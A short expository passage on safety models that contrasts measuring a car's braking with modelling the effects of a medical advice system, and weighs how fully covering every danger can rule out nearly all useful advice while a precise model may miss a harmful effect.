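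The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can build models that include every important danger and still permit useful actions. For the car, engineers can measure how well it brakes on different surfaces and choose a cautious value. For a medical advice system, a model that allowed for every possible effect on a patient might rule out nearly all advice, while a more precise model could leave out the effect that causes harm.
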